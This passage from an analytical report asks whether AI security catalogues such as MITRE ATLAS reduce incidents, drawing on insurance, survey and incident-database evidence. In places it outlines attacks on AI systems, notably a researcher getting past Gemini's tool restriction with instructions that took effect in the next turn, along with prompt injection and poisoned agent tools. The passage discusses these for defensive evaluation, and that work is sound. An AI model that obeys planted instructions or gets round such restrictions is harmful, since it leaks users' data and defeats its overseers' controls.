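The "yes" answers are also hard to interpret. The question didn't mention any catalogue or particular measure, so a one-page rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot would have counted. People also tend to give answers that make their organisation look good. But about a fifth of the businesses in this group were only considering AI, so they had less reason to have protections already. Fewer than a third of the businesses were asked the question, so the margin of error on the 24% is probably around four percentage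 points. Even so, it seems safe to conclude that most British businesses using AI in late 2025 had no security practices specific to it.

Checks on suppliers were even rarer. Only 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, though 48% of large businesses had. Eleven percent of businesses required suppliers to hold a security certificate. Among large businesses, that share rose from 21% to 41% in a year.

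The number of organisations with a certificate can be far lower than the number that have the measures. Among businesses, 24% reported technical controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, but only 5% reported holding the certificate. The same is probably true of AI, where the certificates are newer and more expensive to prepare for.

### How it goes wrong

Most failures leave signs that a manager can look for without much technical knowledge.

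| What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|
| A measure exists only on paper | The only evidence is a policy, and nobody can give the date of the last test |
| An exception never expires | It has no end date, or the same person keeps renewing it without a new reason |
| The catalogue is out of date | Records have codes but no edition, or the last review is older than several releases |
| Reporting replaces fixing | The company completes more questionnaires while its oldest open finding gets older |
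| Everyone relies on someone else | Two companies name each other as the owner of a measure |

An exception should stop working automatically when it expires, because an expiry date recorded only in a spreadsheet depends on somebody remembering to check it. If the sales team gets permission to let the assistant search external email until the end of March, the setting should switch off on 1 April unless the head of sales signs again.

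According to DSIT, 17% of British businesses with a cyber security policy had last reviewed it more than a year earlier. With monthly releases, ATLAS could change a dozen times in a year.

Reporting takes time that the same people could spend on repairs. At ten minutes a question, the AI-CAIQ takes more than 50 hours to complete. That may be worthwhile for a supplier with hundreds of customers who would otherwise send their own forms. A small team that knows of a leak should fix it before filling in the form.

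### Absorbing a monthly release

For a company that uses ATLAS, keeping up should take one person a few hours a month:

1. Save the new file under its release number and keep the old one.
2. Use a script to list every technique, mitigation, link and case study that MITRE has added, removed or changed. Compare the text as well as the dates, because a date may be wrong and a new link may not change the date of the mitigation it belongs to.
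3. Set aside entries for kinds of AI that the company doesn't use, and note why.
4. For each remaining technique, check whether a measure already in place would interrupt it. If not, give the gap to an owner with a deadline.
5. Read the new and revised mitigations, and record whether the company has adopted or rejected each one.
6. Add a test for at least one new technique that could affect the system.
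7. Write the release number on the record, even if nothing else has changed.

The insurer could have skipped the July 2026 release's revised entries on image classifiers and other predictive models. The new mitigation on resource limits would have been relevant, because MITRE recommends limiting an agent's retries, tool calls and spending. The insurer can't set most of these limits itself, so the right action would have been to ask the software firm about them.

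Some entries need attention before the monthly review. The same release adds an entry, labelled "realized", on poisoned tools that attackers publish in public registries for other people's agents to install. An email assistant with a fixed set of tools isn't exposed to this, but a team whose programming agents install tools from such registries should check the installed tools the day it reads the entry.

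## Do adopters suffer fewer incidents? Evidence from general cybersecurity

General security checklists are much older than AI ones, so researchers and insurers have had time to compare organisations that use them with those that don't. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, dates from 2014 and requires measures in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt software updates.

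### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The UK cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, made the boldest case for the Cyber Essentials scheme in a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. She said certified organisations were 92% less likely than others to claim on their insurance, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. The *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* from IASME, which runs the scheme, gives the same percentage.

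The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) gives a figure of 80% for claims made in 2022. This figure compares certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy, which is fairer than comparing them with all British businesses. But the evaluation's summary doesn't give the number of claims. In two groups of equal size, "92% fewer" could mean 2 claims against 25 or 200 against 2,500, and the first would be much weaker evidence.

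Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, mostly about their opinions. It did not try to count successful attacks itself, because many organisations never have one and others may not admit to it. Among the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the measures protect against common threats. But the other group reported similarly high understanding and confidence, and Pye Tait thinks they were probably overconfident.

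The survey also reached the two groups in different ways. Certification companies passed it on to their own customers, so satisfied customers may have been more likely to answer. Most of the comparison group was recruited through phone calls to 8,845 organisations, of which 491 took part.

Clark also said that organisations which require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer such incidents, and 57% found it too difficult to judge. IASME cites St James's Place, which requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its partner network and reports "around 80% reduction" in incidents, but one firm's before-and-after figure can't show what would have happened without the requirement.

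Certified organisations are rare and disproportionately large. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate in February 2024. According to Pye Tait, the scheme had certified 31% of large businesses but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff.

### How a useless list can appear to work

Firms that choose to adopt a list probably differ from other firms in ways that affect their security, a problem called confounding. Suppose that 4% of well-run firms and 10% of other firms have an incident each year, whether or not they adopt a list, and that well-run firms are more likely to adopt one. Adopters would then have a lower incident rate even though the list had no effect.

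| | Well-run firms | Other firms | Expected incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 adopters | 160 | 40 | 10.4 | 5.2% |
| 800 non-adopters | 240 | 560 | 65.6 | 8.2% |

Adopters have a 37% lower incident rate, even though the list does not prevent incidents. Comparing well-run adopters with well-run non-adopters would show that the list has no effect, because both groups have a rate of 4%, but researchers can rarely tell which firms are well run.

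In this example, however, confounding could produce a difference of at most 60%, even if every adopter were well run and no other firm were. Confounding alone could explain the 92% figure only if some hidden quality of certified firms made claims at least 12.5 times rarer. That seems unlikely, so Cyber Essentials probably prevents some incidents, unless the figure is based on a handful of claims or certified firms are less inclined to make them. The second is plausible because eligible organisations get insurance at no extra cost with their certificate, and some may forget they have it.

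There are signs of confounding in real data too. Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies of real organisations, describes a study of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Of the victims that used multi-factor authentication, 69% paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't use it. Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and does nothing to restore locked files. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms using it are better prepared in general, for example to recover from an attack.

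The usual remedy is to choose at random which organisations get the list, but none of the studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed was a randomised trial. According to IASME, a public programme has already paid for 311 small organisations to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. If a programme like this had more applicants than places, a lottery would create two similar groups to compare. Each group would need about 435 organisations to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of organisations that have an incident each year.

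### Why adopters sometimes report more incidents

Confounding can also make a useful measure look harmful. In 2020 and 2021, an official survey asked Israeli businesses which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had had to handle an attack in the past 12 months. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed the 993 firms that knew of the government's 2017 security guidance. Of these, 46% had handled an attack. Among firms of similar size and type, each extra measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident.

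The measures surely didn't cause the attacks. Firms that attract attackers have more reason to protect themselves, and many firms buy protection after an attack. Gandal and colleagues tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, which is a factor that changes how many measures a firm has but should affect incidents in no other way. They used a firm's statement that it had fully implemented the guidance. For six basic measures (strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption), the calculation works like this:

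1. Firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 points more likely than similar firms to have all six measures.
2. The published estimates imply that these firms were also about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident.
3. If the whole difference in incidents is due to the six measures, having all six must lower the chance of an incident by 5.8 ÷ 0.154, or about 38 points.

For the riskiest firms, this means a fall from 80% to 42%. The result depends heavily on the assumption in step 3. Gandal and colleagues regard implementing the guidance as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant firms may also prevent incidents in other ways, such as by checking unusual payment requests. The estimated effect of the six measures would then include the benefits of those other precautions. Gandal and colleagues believe they have, if anything, underestimated the effect, because some firms probably implemented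 the guidance only after an attack.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 22 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one much larger than the estimate (p = 0.09). The survey counted failed attacks if staff had to deal with them, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. On the other hand, 81% of the firms that received the survey answered it, because the law required them to, and the funding came from American and Israeli public science foundations rather than a company with a commercial interest in the result.

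Research on American hospitals shows why the timing of security investment matters. Gandal and colleagues cite one study in which hospitals that invested more had more breaches. Another study separated investments made before a breach from those made after, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to have a later breach.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) observed the order of events directly. The study matched 102 American organisations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries, then counted how many of five security functions, such as protection and recovery, each organisation had products for.

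| | Before the attacks (2018) | After the attacks (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked organisations | 1.54 | 2.42 |
| Other organisations | 1.51 | 1.93 |

In 2018, the future victims had just as many security functions covered as the other organisations. By 2022 their protection was 25% broader, but they had bought much of it later, so the 2022 data alone could be misleading as evidence that security products don't work. The 2018 figures also don't support the idea that a wider range of products prevents ransomware. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the database records which products an organisation had but not how well it used them. The work has the same public funders as the Israeli study and some of the same researchers.

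Better detection can also hide a real benefit. If a list cuts the true yearly incident rate from 10% to 5%, but the logging it includes raises the share of incidents that firms notice from 40% to 80%, the recorded rate stays at 4% (10% × 0.4 before, 5% × 0.8 after) and the list appears useless. Cyber Essentials may have some of this effect, since 64% of certificate holders told Pye Tait that certification helps them identify common attacks. Insurance claims are less prone to this problem for ransomware, which victims can hardly overlook, than for covert data theft.

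### Which measures go with fewer claims

Insurers and brokers often ask customers about their security before selling a policy, and they know which customers had losses. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan, combined organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, Marsh McLennan divided the rate of claims and reported incidents among organisations that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the measure had twice the rate of those with it.

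| Measure | Ratio | Organisations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce secure settings on all systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that limits administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly tests with fake phishing emails | 1.76 | 89% |
| Fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

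Hardening had by far the highest ratio, 5.58, but only 4% of the organisations lacked it. If 1,000 organisations had answered, and 2% of those with hardening had an incident, that ratio would depend on four or five incidents among the 40 without it. An organisation that lacks a control nearly all its peers have is probably behind in other ways too.

The two results on patching (installing fixes for known flaws) also suggest confounding. Fixing critical flaws quickly had a smaller ratio than fixing high-severity flaws quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. One likely reason is that the few organisations that fix even the less serious flaws within a week are unusually careful about everything. Marsh McLennan tested each measure on its own, without adjusting for the other measures or for an organisation's size.

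Multi-factor authentication did surprisingly badly. The ratio was 1.25 for remote logins but 0.85 for administrators' accounts, so organisations that used it for those accounts had slightly more incidents. Organisations that used it for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data together did better, with a ratio of 1.44. By contrast, Woods and Seymour cite a Microsoft study in which it cut the risk of a break-in to individual accounts by 99%, and a Google study in which prompts on a user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones.

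These results don't necessarily conflict. An organisation may protect 95% of its accounts and still lose its data through one of the others, and attackers can get in without an account by exploiting a flaw in a server. Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh McLennan's customers may be large organisations with more skilled attackers. Microsoft and Google were testing their own products, so they had an interest in good results.

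The broker's later research gives smaller effects. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) still ranks hardening first, but the benefits it quantifies are modest:

- Organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, equivalent to a ratio of 1.15.
- Multi-factor authentication that resists phishing went with a 9% lower chance of a breach than weaker kinds.
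- Each 25-point increase in the share of computers with software that detects and responds to attacks went with a further 10% decrease.

The last two results compare better and worse versions of the same measure, so they don't show that the measures have become less effective. They also reflect how common the measures now are. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of organisations using the detection software rose from 82% to 91% between Marsh McLennan's two reports. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that nearly all organisations now have multi-factor authentication, so knowing that an organisation has it is much less informative than it used to be.

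Response exercises rank near the top of a list of ways to prevent breaches, which is surprising because they rehearse what to do after one. Marsh McLennan argues that the exercises encourage better security in general. They may, but organisations that already take security seriously are also more likely to hold them.

In their review of 18 studies, Woods and Seymour found that fewer incidents were most strongly linked to patching quickly and to reducing the attack surface, the parts of a network that an attacker can reach. One insurer found that customers running software that its maker no longer updated were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. How well an organisation carried out a measure seemed to matter more than whether it had the measure, so Woods and Seymour doubt that laws requiring particular measures would reduce risk much.

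Eleven of the 18 studies came from industry, often with few details of the method, and Woods and Seymour have ties to insurers. Reassuringly, the two leading measures are mostly routine work for an IT team, not products that the studies' sponsors sell. But many of the studies scanned networks from outside, which easily detects open connections and old software but can't detect staff training, so the ranking may partly reflect what was easiest to measure.

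Investigations of individual incidents are a useful check because they can show how the attacker got in. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* describes Woods's reading of forensic reports from insurance claims. About half of the incidents began with firewalls or VPNs, which connect remote staff to a company's network, and another 20% began with other remote-access devices. Stolen passwords for accounts without multi-factor authentication were the root cause of 40% to 60% of incidents, and most of the others involved flaws that the victim hadn't patched. These reports cover only victims, so they can't show how many organisations with the same weaknesses avoided an incident. Even so, they are a good reason not to take the 0.85 for administrators' accounts as evidence against multi-factor authentication.

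### Null and mixed results

Some studies found no benefit. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) analysed a survey of Canadian businesses, 18.0% of which had an incident in 2021. None of the individual security measures, including anti-malware software and access controls, had a statistically significant link with incidents. Businesses with a security certification were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have an incident than those without one. If certification had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear by chance more than half the time (p = 0.58).

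This is weak evidence that the measures don't work. The survey has the same timing problem as the uncorrected Israeli data, and businesses tend to adopt several measures together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. The analysis also found fewer incidents at businesses where women held over 60% of the cyber security jobs, but it tested so many factors that this result could easily be due to chance. Still, the study suggests that a certificate may not be a reliable sign that a business is safer.

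Results for ISO 27001 certificates are also unclear. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which found that certification had mixed effects on technical security.

*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) reports a more positive result. Incidents fell by an average of 35% in 15 organisations after they applied its framework for estimating the likelihood of attacks. The four financial organisations saw falls of only 4% to 9%, which implies an average of about 45% for the other 11. The paper attributes this difference to strict regulation, which had already made the financial organisations secure. That is plausible, and it would mean that a list helps most where security is poor. But the study had no comparison group. Organisations often seek help after an unusually bad year, and incidents would probably fall after such a year anyway.

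Overall trends can't show whether adopters suffer fewer incidents either. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) shows that the insurer's customers made claims 7% more often in 2025 than the year before, the highest rate since 2021. Security measures were spreading at the same time, but attackers were also becoming more active, and claims might have risen faster without the measures.

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a customer's risk, so they have a strong incentive to find out which measures work. Yet *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that insurers still struggle to tell precisely which customers are at greater risk, partly because they can't see much of what happens inside a customer's systems. This suggests that a completed checklist is not a reliable guide to future incidents.

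### Coverage studies

Supporters of a mitigation catalogue often cite how many attacks it covers. The CIS Community Defense Model, from the nonprofit that publishes the widely used CIS Controls, counts the ATT&CK techniques that those controls defend against. It doesn't measure whether organisations that adopt the controls have fewer incidents.

Cyber Essentials has similar figures. Woods and Seymour describe a study of four invented companies and 137 software flaws that could affect them. The scheme's measures fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the flaws. However, this result assumes that companies install updates promptly, which many don't. The flaws were also chosen at random, while attackers choose useful ones and only ever exploit about 5% of flaws.

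*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) compared the Cyber Essentials scheme with detailed accounts of 45 real incidents and judged that patching would have been effective in 19 of them, or 42%. An earlier study had put the figure at 87.5%. The 2024 paper also found that the scheme does little about human mistakes and lacks measures for logging and monitoring. Estimates of how well the same controls work can therefore vary widely with the attacks researchers study, and even the 42% is a judgement about what would have helped.

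These studies are still useful for finding gaps. A company could learn from the 45 incidents that it needs staff training as well as Cyber Essentials. But it can't combine the 98.5% with the 92% fall in claims, because they don't measure the same benefit.

### What carries over to AI systems

Reducing the attack surface and patching quickly have the best support of all the measures in these studies. The results for both are consistent across studies with quite different data, and it is clear why they would work, since an attacker can't use a service that is switched off or a flaw that has been patched. There is also good evidence that multi-factor authentication protects accounts if an organisation applies it everywhere. The evidence for monitoring and for limits on administrator rights is thinner and comes mostly from questionnaires. The Cyber Essentials claims data and the Israeli study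 offer encouraging evidence for adopting a whole list, but neither gives a reliable estimate of the benefit.

Much of this applies directly to AI systems, because they run on ordinary servers and people reach them through ordinary accounts. For example, the group that sold access to Microsoft's AI service got in with customers' exposed credentials. The older research is therefore indirect evidence for many of the 12 ATLAS mitigations that MITRE classes as ordinary technical security. A company about to buy a prompt-injection filter should first check that its servers are up to date and that nobody can log in to them with just a password.

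The older evidence barely covers failures inside the model. Pain and Romanosky describe prompt injection as a growing threat, but the claims studies don't test any defence against it. A company with a Cyber Essentials certificate, fully patched computers and multi-factor authentication on every account could still have lost data to EchoLeak, which needed neither a stolen password nor malware.

A fast patching schedule also protects the software around a model much better than it protects the model itself. A software update can remove a particular flaw completely, and the company can check that it has installed the update, whereas training a model against prompt injection only makes successful attacks rarer.

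Reducing the attack surface has a closer counterpart in AI security, such as removing tools that an agent doesn't need or blocking external images in its answers. The reasoning is the same, so these are sensible measures to try first. But we can't use the ratio of 5.58 for hardening to predict their benefit, because it is based on claims from 2020 and 2021, before companies used agents of this kind.

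How an organisation carries out a measure probably matters in AI security, as it does in general cybersecurity. A "yes" to "guardrails" on a questionnaire is as vague as a "yes" to "multi-factor authentication", so anyone studying AI catalogues should also record how organisations carry out each measure.

Researchers will also have to account for confounding, which may be worse for AI catalogues than for older checklists. The early entrants to the Cloud Security Alliance's AI programme include Anthropic and Microsoft, which have far larger security teams than most companies. If they have fewer incidents than a small firm with a chatbot, the catalogue may explain little of the difference. They are also much more attractive targets, so they could have more incidents even if the catalogue works.

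## Do adopters suffer fewer incidents? Evidence from AI systems

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing AI incidents at organisations that adopted a mitigation catalogue with those at organisations that didn't. One search of arXiv, a large site for research papers, found no such comparisons since 2025, but it would have missed a study that an insurer or security company published on its own website. The nearest result was *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, the before-and-after study of 15 organisations, which wasn't about AI and had no comparison group. But it matched each organisation's changes in security measures to its incidents over the same periods, and a study of AI catalogues would need similar records.

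The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from surveys of companies that have had a breach, insurance claims and public lists of incidents.

### IBM's breach surveys

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed staff at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these organisations, 13% reported a breach that came from a security incident on an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who can use a model and its data. The group contained about 78 organisations, so only about two had the controls.

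IBM concludes that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached". The survey can't show this, because it covered only organisations that had been breached. If the controls did nothing and 97% of all organisations lacked them, about 97% of the victims would lack them too.

The same problem affects the next year's figure. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls. What this implies about the controls depends on how common they are among organisations in general:

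| Share of all organisations that lack the controls | AI breach rate without the controls, compared with the rate with them |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 times as high |
| 80% | 2.9 times as high |
| 92% | The same |
| 95% | 0.6 times as high |

The first row may look like the right one, because IBM also reports that only 40% of the 602 organisations in its 2026 sample used access controls on AI models and data. Of the full sample, 21% had an AI breach. Combining these figures gives AI breach rates of about 4% for organisations with controls and 32% for those without.

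The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 92% refers to "proper" controls and the 40% to any access controls. A company that has just lost data through its chatbot is unlikely to call its controls proper.

Surveying only organisations that had a breach can also make controls look effective when they are not. Suppose AI access controls do nothing, and 10 in every 1,000 organisations have an AI breach whether or not they use them. Organisations with the controls also have better monitoring, so a further 90 in every 1,000 discover another kind of breach, compared with 30 in every 1,000 of the rest. In a survey of breached organisations, 10% of those with the controls (10 of 100) would report an AI breach, compared with 25% of those without (10 of 40), so the controls would appear to prevent more than half of AI breaches.

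The rise in AI breaches from 13% to 21% is hard to interpret too. Ponemon recruits a different sample each year. In 2025, another 8% of the organisations didn't know whether their breach had involved AI, and that share is as large as the whole rise. IBM acknowledges that the sample isn't scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

One comparison in IBM's 2025 report covers the cost of a breach rather than the chance of having one, so it doesn't need data from unbreached organisations. Breaches cost about $147,000 (roughly 3%) less than average at organisations with AI governance policies. This is the closest the surveys come to comparing adopters with non-adopters. But IBM examined each factor separately, and organisations with an AI policy probably have better security in other ways. Most of the breaches also did not involve an attack on an AI model.

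IBM has a commercial interest in these results. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the kinds of identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour. The surveys are more useful for learning how attackers got in. According to IBM (2026), the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised applications, plug-ins or interfaces between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). These figures support securing the ordinary software around a model first, though they don't show how many breaches that would prevent.

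### Insurance claims

Insurers' records have an advantage over surveys because claims cost insurers money, so they have to investigate them. The insurer Resilience reports no incurred losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of AI agents in the first half of 2026 (*2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report*, 2026). Its customers are mostly medium-sized and large companies, with average revenue of about $2 billion.

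Deception through false messages, voices or requests accounted for 85.3% of losses. Attackers sometimes used AI. In one case, a finance chief sent money after joining a call on which AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a lawyer discussed an urgent acquisition. The bank recovered the money. Most measures for protecting AI systems would have been irrelevant, because the company's own AI wasn't the target. Resilience recommends calling the real chief executive on a known number.

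The absence of losses seems to contradict IBM's average cost of $5.89 million per prompt-injection incident, but both could be right. IBM's breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026, so the two periods overlap by only two months. Ponemon also estimated costs, including lost business, from interviews, whereas only 3.4% of Resilience's claims in the half-year led to an incurred loss. IBM's average is based on at most 34 organisations, because no type of incident affected more than 27% of the roughly 126 with an AI breach.

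A total of zero also doesn't prove that losses are very rare. If each policy had a 0.3% chance of such a loss every half-year, an insurer with 1,000 policies would still see none in about 5% of half-years. Resilience expects losses from attacks by AI agents to lag behind the attacks. It also sorts losses by where the attack began, so some may be in another category. For example, a leak through a supplier's AI assistant could count as a vendor loss.

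Resilience sells insurance and advice on measuring risk, so its report's recommendation that companies measure their risk deserves more caution than its loss figures. Those figures don't separate customers that use an AI catalogue from those that don't. Even if they did, there would be nothing to compare until at least one group had AI losses.

### Incident databases

A public list of incidents can show that an attack is possible and how it happened. To calculate a rate, researchers also need to know how many systems were exposed. If attackers successfully attack 20 email assistants in a year, the rate is 2% if 1,000 assistants were in use and 0.002% if a million were. To compare adopters with non-adopters, researchers would need the number of incidents and the number of exposed systems for each group.

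The AI Incident Database is a public collection of alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. It held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that submissions come from journalists, users and researchers, and links 320 incidents in the database to 47 AI companies. A company could have many entries because its products are unsafe, because many people use them or because reporters watch it closely.

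Few entries in the database seem to involve the attacks that security catalogues address. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 of its incidents, reported between May and November 2025. Misuse made up 61%, unreliable output such as invented facts 27%, and supply-chain problems 5%. Some categories may be small because companies don't disclose internal failures, according to the paper. Many attacks probably go unreported too, because a company that finds a prompt injection in its own logs has little reason to make it public.

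The ATLAS case studies concern security, but 50 of the 68 are exercises, and the number of exercises depends on what researchers choose to test. Four exercises targeted the AI assistant OpenClaw between 25 January and 3 February 2026, probably because researchers were interested in a newly popular product. They don't show that OpenClaw was more dangerous than products researchers didn't test at the time.

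The 18 real incidents have a different bias, which comes from who reported them. Security companies reported eight, and the maker of the abused product, such as Microsoft or Anthropic, reported another six. None of the reporters MITRE names was only a customer using somebody else's AI, although such customers make up much of the catalogues' audience.

The entries also differ greatly in size. One covers Tay, a single Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse. Another covers ShadowRay, in which attackers spent at least seven months taking over servers that ran Ray, a program for managing AI workloads. The researchers who found it estimated that the affected machines were worth almost $1 billion. Each counts as one incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), nobody has settled whether the same failure in many deployments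 is one incident or many.

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing service, launched in September 2024, might collect cases that never become public. Trusted contributors submit incidents and receive anonymised data about others' incidents. Colter and colleagues compare it to an aviation industry service for sharing safety data. Anonymity should encourage companies to report, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether a victim had adopted a catalogue. Colter and colleagues say the most useful details to share are the affected AI artifacts, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. The data would be much more useful for judging mitigations if it also included the defences that were in place.

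### Which measures would have stopped past incidents?

Even without knowing incident rates, researchers could examine past incidents and judge which listed measure would have prevented each one. Two further searches of arXiv found no such analysis of AI incidents. The closest was *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies the recorded actions that organisations took after AI incidents. The results can show how organisations respond, but a company may respond with a measure that wouldn't have prevented the incident.

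Anyone who tried the analysis would have to guard against hindsight bias. Once we know how an attack worked, it is easy to find a measure that sounds as if it would have stopped it. Three ATLAS cases show how that judgement can be wrong.

In the Clearview AI case, a misconfigured server let anybody register an account and reach the company's private code. MITRE concludes that companies need good basic security, including least privilege, multi-factor authentication and monitoring. This is good advice, but multi-factor authentication would probably not have kept out the researcher who got in this way, because someone who can register a new account can usually register their own phone with it.

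Even nightly vulnerability scanning might not have stopped the ShadowRay attackers from taking control of a company's servers. The company behind Ray disputed that the missing login check was a flaw, because it intended the software for use only inside a safe network. As a result, scanners that looked for known flaws in the code didn't report the missing check.

In the third case, Google had already stopped its Gemini assistant from using sensitive tools in the same turn in which it read untrusted text. A researcher got around this by planting instructions that took effect in the next turn. An analyst working from the catalogue would probably have credited "Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data" with preventing this attack. Google's restriction didn't prevent it, although one that lasted for the rest of the session might well have.

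A fairer analysis would give reviewers a description of each system before the attack, mixed with descriptions of similar systems that nobody attacked. The reviewers would choose measures and specify their settings without knowing what happened. Other people would then check those settings against the attack, ideally by repeating it on a test copy of the system. This would take much longer than matching incidents to a list, and it would still only estimate what might have happened with those measures in place.

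### What an organisation can measure for itself

A single company can't learn much from its own incident count. If its chance of an incident is 4% a year, it will have one every 25 years on average, so it should expect none in any given year, with or without good defences. It needs to measure things that happen more often.

**Attack success before and after a measure** is the most informative. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example sends 200 hostile test emails to a copy of its assistant, and 24 of them extract a fake policy number. With a new restriction in place, six of another 200 do. The success rate has fallen from 12% to 3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 14 percentage points. The insurer should alternate between the two settings on the same day, because its supplier might update the model between separate tests. Some of the emails should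 be adaptive attacks, written to get around the new restriction.

**Blocked attempts** are easy to count, but a rise could mean more attacks, a better filter or more false alarms. If a filter blocks 500 messages in a month and staff find five real attacks in a random sample of 50, about 50 of the blocked messages were probably real attacks. The count also leaves out attacks the filter missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

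A company should measure time to fix from the first report of a weakness to the test that confirms the repair. If it stops counting when a developer closes the ticket, it will understate how long its repairs take. It should publish the age of its oldest open problem next to the typical time to fix, because a team can improve its average by fixing easy problems and leaving the hard one open.

Near misses are attacks that got past at least one measure but did no harm. Each record of one should include which measures failed and which one worked. Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for AI. A company can start its own, but it shouldn't reward managers for low numbers, because they could most easily reduce reported near misses by no longer looking for them.

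### A study that could settle the question

The best design would be a lottery, like the one suggested earlier for Cyber Essentials. Of the organisations that want to adopt the same catalogue, a random half would start immediately and the rest a year later. The waiting group would serve as the comparison for the first year.

If organisations won't accept a lottery, researchers could use the organisations' own adoption dates and match each adopter with one that hasn't started but is similar in size, industry, previous incidents, and what its AI can read and do. A company whose agent pays invoices is a poor match for one whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours. Matching still can't account for qualities that nobody recorded, such as how careful the staff are.

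Both groups should have the same logging from the beginning, or the adopters might report more incidents simply because they notice more. This means that the study couldn't test the logging measures in the catalogue. The researchers should also fix the following before the first incident:

- The outcome. For example, an incident could be any case in which an outsider used the organisation's AI system to obtain data, change data or trigger an action without permission. Reviewers would apply the definition without knowing which group the organisation was in.
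- The edition of the catalogue.
- The way to record how fully each organisation carries out each measure. An adviser at Resilience observes that every client knows it needs multi-factor authentication, but few can say what percentage of their privileged accounts have it.
- The groups. An organisation that promises to adopt the catalogue and then doesn't should stay in the adopting group, because removing the failures would leave only the most capable adopters.

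The number of organisations needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly incident rates without and with the catalogue, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 4% to 2%, the answer is about 1,140 organisations per group, or 2,280 in all. The researchers would expect about 46 incidents in the waiting group and 23 among the adopters.

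| Yearly incident rate without the catalogue | With it | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| 1.54% | 0.77% | 3,020 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

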